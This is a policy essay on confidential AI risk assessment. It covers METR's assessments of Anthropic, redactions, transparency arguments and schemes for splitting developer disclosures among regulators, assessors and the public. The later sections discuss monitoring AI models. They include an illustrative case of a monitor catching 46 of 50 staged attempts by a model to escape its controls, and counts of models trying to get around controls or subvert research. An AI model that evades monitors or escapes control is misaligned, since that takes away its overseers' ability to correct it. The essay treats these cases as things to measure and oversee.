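A developer that shares this much with an assessor needs to know that the information will not leak. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and marks documents and chat channels with their level. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can generate or read its outputs. They give the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. For each evaluation, METR also makes a secret copy of its code that only the people working on that evaluation can open.

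Many of the rules are meant to prevent careless mistakes. METR warns its staff about thin walls, bets on public prediction markets, and meeting titles that appear on room displays. Staff should not even confirm that METR has no access to a particular model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it does have access to. New employees practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its technical controls include logins that work only from approved devices, a list of permitted software, and security tests at least once a year.

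These measures have not kept attackers away. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. In the Anthropic exercise, METR had no access to the unreleased models, so a break-in at METR could not have given attackers a way to use them.

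Keeping information within small groups also makes an assessment worse, because the people excluded to prevent leaks might have caught mistakes. Cotra recalls on her blog Planned Obsolescence that for months only a tiny group at METR could discuss everything the four companies had provided. Once the redactions were settled, more people could join the discussion, and they raised many points the group had not considered. In a related exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks testing defences from inside a company and had to hide from his manager how it was going.

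### Where the arrangement depends on goodwill

METR admits that the four-company pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Its work depends on good relationships with developers, which it says affected both the pilot's rules and its own decisions during the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason and pushed back on redactions only when it thought they were especially important. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and these admissions don't show that they are wrong, but readers can't tell how many redactions METR thought unnecessary and accepted anyway.

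An assessor's dependence on AI companies for access is a bigger problem than money. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. A company that disliked a report could decline to take part next time, and METR would lose the information that makes its assessments valuable.

So far Anthropic has not reacted this way to criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, among other things. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR far more access to study the same subject. METR then published the comparison of the August report's two versions while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares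 to the public. This is good evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic and keep its access, but it is no evidence of how other developers would react, or how Anthropic would react under different managers.

The number of redactions is a poor guide to how free an assessor is. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic redact anything or veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the reviewers had seen only the internal risk report, so they had few secrets to reveal. For its study of research speed, METR had better terms and much deeper access, but lost most of its best evidence to redactions. A law that penalised redactions would encourage developers to show their assessors less.

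### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants these evaluators to have no equity in the company. Besides METR, it works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

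This reasoning fits much of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. An analysis of what slows down automated research would show a rival which problems to solve first, and METR's reasons for crediting AI probably describe which parts of the work AI now does well. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the removed details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

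Anthropic also took on a risk that its competitors did not. METR's list of past assessments includes no comparable study of another developer. If Anthropic could not have redacted anything, it would probably have shared much less, and the public might never have seen the scores of its unreleased models. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

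None of this shows that each redaction was necessary. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR had gone further a year before, when it compared the redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked (METR, 2025). An opinion like this reveals none of the developer's secrets and gives the public an outside view of whether the redactions are justified.

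### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra wants much more openness than either exercise achieved. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, she argues that it is too early for assessors to spend their time verifying companies' safety claims. She says the science of how people might lose control of AI is immature, and most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She thinks assessors should instead investigate the main questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an assessor was not lying, but they could form their own view of its difficult judgements.

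She expects developers to benefit too. Competitors face legal and social barriers to exchanging details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from published accounts, which are seldom detailed enough to copy. Publication would also bring in scientists who have less to gain from fast progress than companies' employees. And it would let others judge the assessors, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

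Her experience of the four-company pilot supports part of this. METR had to decide what argument it wanted to make about risk, then write questions with an obvious connection to it. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR saw them. A friend of hers compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

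But an assessor can solve this problem without publishing anything, provided it can follow up on surprises. At Anthropic, METR could ask researchers what the internal figures meant. Cotra herself favors more assessments by people embedded in companies. Publication instead lets outsiders judge whether the assessor reached a sensible conclusion from what it saw.

Her argument works best for evidence about safeguards and training for good behaviour, where a rival that copied the work would become safer. It is weaker for evidence about the speed of research, because those details would help a rival go faster. She accepts that assessors will have to redact some intellectual property. She cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, which explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code, as an example of what is achievable.

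On Planned Obsolescence she also discusses a more radical idea from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would regulate advanced AI together, and everyone could see almost anything that an AI researcher could see. That would include training code and model designs, but not model weights or customers' data. Outsiders could then investigate questions nobody had thought to ask, and check directly whether a company was following a rule.

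Cotra concedes that total openness would nearly wipe out some very valuable intellectual property and erase much of the US lead over China. The plan tries to deal with the race by having both countries agree to slow down. Without that agreement, publishing training code would give every rival the method, so her case for total openness offers little guidance to a legislature acting alone. She expects the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside audits.

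### Terms for the next assessment

METR has proposed further assessments and wants clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and the public. One easy change would be to let the assessor say publicly when a company withdraws after granting access. Companies could still refuse to take part, and more might refuse at the start, but outsiders can at least see that decision and ask about it.

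The assessor could also say whether the redacted evidence raised or lowered its estimates. Readers know that METR's conclusions about Anthropic relied on redacted evidence, but not how much METR's estimates would change without it. METR could publish the estimate it would have made from the public evidence alone beside its actual estimate. Readers could then see from the difference how much the redactions matter and how much they are taking on trust.

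For the most important judgements, a second reader should see the missing evidence. A few experts from another organisation, bound by the same duty of confidentiality, could read METR's reasons for the 80% figure and say whether they agreed. Mowshowitz supports the stronger remedy of having Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. That would get past the company's redactions, but it would also give a detailed account of automated research to politicians and their staff, some of whom want American companies to go faster.

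Redactions should also have a review date. An assessor that still has the original text can check every six months whether a passage remains sensitive.

These terms would improve a voluntary assessment, but a developer could still refuse them. A legal right of access would let an assessor contest redactions without fearing that it won't be invited back. But it might also make the access worse, because staff might speak less freely. Anthropic's researchers volunteered opinions to METR, including one researcher's view that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. If the company had a legal duty to answer, it might send the same question to a lawyer first. A legislature could reduce this danger by guaranteeing the assessor access to records and staff while barring officials from basing penalties on candid remarks made in interviews.

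## Dividing one report among regulator, assessor and public

If officials, an outside assessor and the public all get the same report, it must either omit information that officials need or reveal information that thieves and rivals want. A legislature can avoid this by deciding who gets each item, in what form and when. It can start from the lists researchers have drawn up of what developers should report about their internal use of AI.

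### What to ask the developer

Charnock and colleagues sort the information into four categories. For each, they describe the harm that disclosure could do and a way to reduce it:

| Category | Examples | Harm from disclosure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; lead over public models; share of internal computing power | Reveals research strategy or a coming training run; pushes rivals to go faster | Publish trends instead of raw figures; tell regulators first and the public after a short delay |
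| Usage | Tasks given to internal models; how long they work unsupervised; share of training changes that a human expert reviews | Reveals how the company works; attracts criticism | Publish a summary; give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safety mitigations | Monitors; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misbehaviour | Shows attackers or a misaligned model what to evade; exposes weak safeguards | Publish general training practices; send details of safeguards through secure channels |
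| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; behaviours that staff watch for | Embarrasses the company; discourages it from examining itself | Publish a summary; keep outside reviews confidential |

Dividing the report protects a company better from rivals and attackers than from embarrassment. A public summary can spare the company bad press, but a regulator who reads the full version may still conclude that the company's safeguards are poor. Charnock and colleagues accept this because they think developers gain from finding such weaknesses early.

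They also worry that a developer will read about a competitor's weaker rules and use them to excuse its own. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommend having developers argue that an internal model adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. This standard has a similar problem. The comparison is a good way to find out what is new about a model, but it is a poor test of whether the model is safe enough, because the standard gets looser each time someone releases a more dangerous model.

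Charnock and colleagues chose their four priority questions (on capability differences, safety mitigations, worrying behaviours and human review) partly because developers already disclose some of this information. For example, OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and under its safety policy, Anthropic's risk reports will cover internal models that may be riskier than its public ones.

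That means the four questions take little effort to answer, but a developer could also answer them badly. The first is only about how capabilities differ "broadly", so a developer could reply that its internal model is better at hacking. A legislature should make the developer name at least one task that the internal model can do and its public models cannot, so that browser makers could act on the answer.

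### When to report

Charnock and colleagues would separate the reports due at every significant change or every 90 days from the documents that accompany new products, because a company may use a model for research that never leads to a product. They expect most of the cost to come at the start, when the company must inventory its internal models.

They leave "significant change" for others to define, and point to Delaney and colleagues for one approach. Under that approach, the developer asks whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, perhaps because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. The developer then asks whether the change undermines its safety case, its structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. If so, it has 14 days to send the regulator an update; otherwise it reports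 at the end of the quarter, so that many small changes can't add up unnoticed.

Charnock and colleagues would also treat any new use of a model on sensitive internal work as a trigger, even if the developer thinks its existing safety case covers that use. This is sensible because an outsider can check whether a use is new more easily than whether the safety case still holds.

### Dividing a report by threat

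Delaney and colleagues divide their report according to who might cause harm. One half covers a model that misbehaves by itself, and the other covers an employee who misuses or steals a model. Each half has evidence on means, motive and opportunity:

| | Misbehaving model | Malicious employee |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Test scores; ability to hide its reasoning | How much the internal model adds to what public models offer |
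| Motive | Behaviour when it seems that nobody is watching | Background checks; records of security violations |
| Opportunity | Permissions; monitoring; attempts to defeat the controls | Number of staff with each kind of access; logging |

A developer can publish a summary of the half about models and send the half about employees to the regulator in a confidential annex. This rule is crude, but a developer can apply it without arguing over every sentence. Some of the half about models still needs redaction, because details of how the developer monitors its models could also help an outside attacker. And the public could safely learn some of the half about employees, such as whether the developer checks the background of everyone who can copy the weights.

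They also want an annex with the full prompts and scoring rules for each test, so that others can repeat it. That annex suits an outside assessor best, because it contains the testing methods that developers are most likely to call trade secrets, and a regulator without technical staff could do little with it.

### Measuring how far AI builds AI

Figures on the automation of AI research are hard to place, because they are among the most useful to officials and the most sensitive for companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and rate the sensitivity of each. They do not call any of them unpublishable, but they rate two as highly sensitive:

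| Sensitivity | Measures |
|---|---|
| Low | AI's scores on research tasks; staff surveys on productivity |
| Low to moderate | Comparisons of AI, human and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misalignment; gains in computing efficiency; how researchers spend their time |
| Moderate | Computing's share of research spending |
| Moderate to high | Defects in AI's work; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research; number and performance of researchers; list of what AI may do without approval |
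| High | AI's role in high-stakes decisions; how the company divides its computing power |

A high sensitivity rating does not always justify secrecy. The two most sensitive measures would reveal strategy to competitors, and a list of permissions could show attackers a weakness. But Chan and colleagues rate defects in AI's work as sensitive because the figure could reveal poor oversight and raise safety concerns, and a regulator would want it for the same reasons. An official should ask which of the three objections explains each rating.

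Some of these measures mean little by themselves. A company has a serious problem if it gives AI a larger role in important decisions while the AI's work contains more defects. A law that sent one of these two figures to the regulator and the other to an assessor might leave nobody able to see the problem, so at least one recipient needs all the measures.

Even the full set of figures can fail to show a sudden change. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might do nearly all research tasks while progress still depends on people for one of them, such as setting the overall direction. When AI learns that last task, research could speed up dramatically while the figures barely change. The recipient therefore also needs a plain description of what the newest model can do.

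Under one proposal, governments would receive confidential reports on four measures: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, the division of computing power, and computing's share of research spending. These reports might give averages for the whole industry.

### Four ways to release less than everything

A summary can state a fact without the detail that would make it dangerous to publish. Someone planning an attack could use a full list of what AI may do without approval, but would gain little from a statement that AI cannot change production code by itself. A good summary is still specific enough to criticise. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it allowed 24 hours for alignment tests before it deployed Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company. Outsiders can argue that this was too short even if they do not know what the tests were.

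A normalised figure replaces a raw number with a comparison. Suppose a company's internal models used 40 million chip-hours in January and 60 million in April. (Figures in the rest of this section are invented unless attributed to a named source.) The company could set January at 100 and report 150 for April, so rivals would learn how fast its use was growing but not how large it was. However, anyone who discovered one raw number could calculate all the others. The company must also keep the same starting point, since a new one could hide a jump.

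Normalising figures addresses the trade-secret objection better than the race objection, because a rival can still see that use rose by half in three months. Percentages can also mislead. A company that spends $6 billion of an $8 billion research budget on computing has a computing share of 75%. If higher chip prices add $1 billion to both the computing bill and the total budget, the share rises to 78%, although the company has automated nothing further.

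Delayed publication suits information that stops being useful to rivals before it stops being useful to readers. For example, a figure that would reveal an upcoming training run is sensitive until the company announces the model, but it can still help researchers understand how quickly the company moved.

Publishing an average hides each company's figure only if enough companies are included. Suppose two companies report that they use 30% and 50% of their computing power for automated research, and the regulator publishes the average, 40%. The first company can double the average and subtract its own 30% to work out that its rival uses 50%.

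Now suppose four companies are at 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%. The average is again 40%, so the figures add up to 160. The company at 20% can work out that the other three add up to 140 and average about 47%, but it cannot tell which of them is at 60%. In general, if *n* companies average *M*, a company at *x* can calculate the average of the others as (*nM* − *x*) / (*n* − 1).

Even with four companies, three that shared their figures could calculate the fourth. A change in membership can also reveal a figure. If three companies average 40% and the average rises to 45% when a fourth joins, the total has gone from 120 to 180, so the newcomer is at 60% unless the others have changed. Rounding helps a little. If the regulator rounds the average of two companies to the nearest 5%, each can estimate the other's figure only to within about 5 points.

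Encryption does not solve this problem. Some cryptographic systems can calculate an average without revealing the separate figures. But *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) defines privacy in such a system as each participant learning nothing beyond what follows from its own figures and the result. The subtraction above uses only those, so the system would not prevent it. The system would protect the figures from a break-in at the regulator, because the regulator would not hold them, but the regulator then could not ask a company why its figure had jumped.

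A published average also shows companies whether they are behind in the race. The company at 20% learns that its rivals average 47%, and a company that knows it is behind may be the most tempted to cut its safety work. A regulator could reduce this danger by publishing the average once a year, or by saying only whether it had risen.

### When a delay defeats the purpose

A warning must reach defenders early enough for them to finish repairs before attackers can use the capability. Suppose browser makers need 12 weeks to repair their software and get users to install the updates, and a similar model may be publicly available in 20 weeks. The warning must then arrive within 8 weeks. A quarterly report could arrive in week 13, too late to meet that deadline. Nobody can predict exactly when a competitor will release a model, so the developer should use the earliest plausible date. If that leaves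 no time to spare, it should warn defenders at once.

Companies expect attackers to catch up quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an August letter whose signatories predicted that AI cyberattacks would grow in number and complexity in the coming months. At that pace, a six-month delay could use up most of the time defenders have.

A developer can often announce a capability and delay access to it, instead of withholding the news. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned a broad release soon but would at first let only trusted testers use the strongest cyber capabilities.

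The cryptographic findings of December 2026 show why the parts of a divided disclosure need different release dates. Users needed the advice urgently, but the methods could stay secret for as long as important systems relied on the weak algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but their explanation came only after the government's warning. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Having an agreed public statement ready before the first warning might have prevented some of this.

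### A worked example

Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can break into fully updated browsers without human help. The model succeeds in 34 of 50 attempts, while the developer's best public model succeeds in 2. It has also found 41 flaws that nobody has repaired. As before, browser makers need 12 weeks to repair them, and a similar model may be public in 20 weeks. Day 0 is the day the developer confirms the result.

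| Item | Reveals a method? | Helps an attacker? | Race signal? | Recipient and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can break into updated browsers without help | No | A little | Yes | Regulator and browser makers, day 3; public, day 90 |
| It succeeds in 34 of 50 attempts, against 2 for the public model | No | A little | Yes, shows the size of the lead | Regulator and assessor, day 14; public, when a comparable model is released |
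| Details of the 41 flaws | No | Yes | No | Each browser maker gets its own flaws, day 3; public, after repair |
| How the developer trained the model to do this | Yes | Yes, if the attacker can train models | Yes | Assessor only, on the developer's premises, if tests leave a serious risk unexplained |
| The model's share of internal computing power rose from 15% to 45% | Hints at strategy | No | Yes | Regulator, each quarter; public, as a yearly industry average |
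| A monitor caught 46 of 50 staged attempts by the model to escape its controls | No | Only details of the 4 misses | No | Rate: regulator, day 14, and public, day 90. Misses: assessor, on the premises, day 14 |
| 120 employees can use the model, 15 of them without filters | No | Yes, shows how many people to target | No | Regulator, in a confidential annex, day 14 |
| A human expert reviews 60% of the model's changes to training code | Hardly | A little | A little | Regulator, day 14; public, day 90 |

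The 14-day dates follow Delaney and colleagues. The warning comes sooner because browser makers can start work once they know about the flaws, without a complete report. If the law provides a coordinator, the coordinator can pass on the warning. The public hears on day 90, when most repairs should be finished and seven weeks remain before a similar model may appear.

Whether to publish the exact score is a close call. Publishing it would show rivals how far ahead the developer is, but the public needs to know whether the model succeeds rarely or usually, because that affects how urgent the updates are. The public statement can say that the model usually succeeds without giving the number.

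The developer should publish the number of tests along with the monitor's success rate. If the monitor misses 4 times in 50 tests, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

The day-90 date should have two exceptions. If another company releases a comparable model on day 40, the developer should publish the capability and the score immediately, because it no longer has a lead to hide and attackers may soon have the same ability. If the news leaks, the developer should publish the capability immediately, so it needs a public statement ready by day 3. The statement should explain what the model can do, how often it succeeds, whether anyone is known to have used the flaws in an attack, when repairs will be ready, and what ordinary users should do.

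Before publishing anything, someone should read all the public items together, along with what the company has already told investors and journalists. Two harmless facts can combine into a sensitive one. For example, if the company has announced its total internal computing power, publishing the model's share of it would reveal the amount the model uses.

### How the division goes wrong

A company may mark everything secret. The clearest sign of such overmarking is that the company gives the same reason for withholding every passage, or withholds kinds of test scores it publishes for released models. Officials can also check whether the company publishes delayed items on time. A law can make overmarking harder by listing the items that are public by default, so that the company has to justify each exception. An assessor can then state whether the missing material matters, as METR does.

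A summary may be too vague to act on. An official can test the one in this example by asking whether its wording would have to change if the model had succeeded in 5 attempts instead of 34. If not, browser makers can't tell how urgently to act. The cryptography announcement had this weakness for ordinary readers. Johnson could report only that the companies' statement "strongly suggests" that no disaster was imminent.

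A company may also stop measuring what it would have to report. Charnock and colleagues raise this danger for public disclosure of governance, but it also applies to confidential reports if regulators punish bad results. Signs of this include a test disappearing from the report soon after its results get worse, or a company saying it has no figure for something it must track anyway, such as spending on computing. Delaney and colleagues would require a developer to explain why it left out any kind of evidence. They cite the assessment of GPT-5 in which METR explained that some sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model's ability to work independently was too limited.

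Incident counts need care because a company that looks harder finds more. Suppose one company reports 12 attempts by its models to get around controls, and staged tests show that its monitors catch 90% of such attempts. The true number is then about 13. Another company reports 3 attempts but catches only 20%, which implies about 15. These estimates assume that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones, and they may be harder. Even so, a regulator that compared only the counts would criticise the wrong company. It should ask for the detection rate with every count, and treat a missing rate as worse than a low one.

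The recipient may lack the staff or authority to respond. If five companies reported the eight items in the example every quarter, the regulator would receive 160 items a year, plus urgent updates. A small expert team could read that many, but an office without an expert could not judge any of them. Delaney and colleagues warn that the value of reporting depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive, and Singer and colleagues write in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Authority matters as much. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". For example, a regulator might learn of a dangerous weakness but have the power only to ask the company to fix it.

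The signs of a weak recipient are slow replies, few questions, and the same unfixed problem in one report after another. A legislature can test the regulator before these signs appear by requiring a drill in which someone sends it a realistic but invented report and measures how long a warning takes to reach the right person at each browser maker. If that takes five weeks, browser makers in this example would have lost five of the eight weeks they could spare, even though the developer met its three-day deadline.
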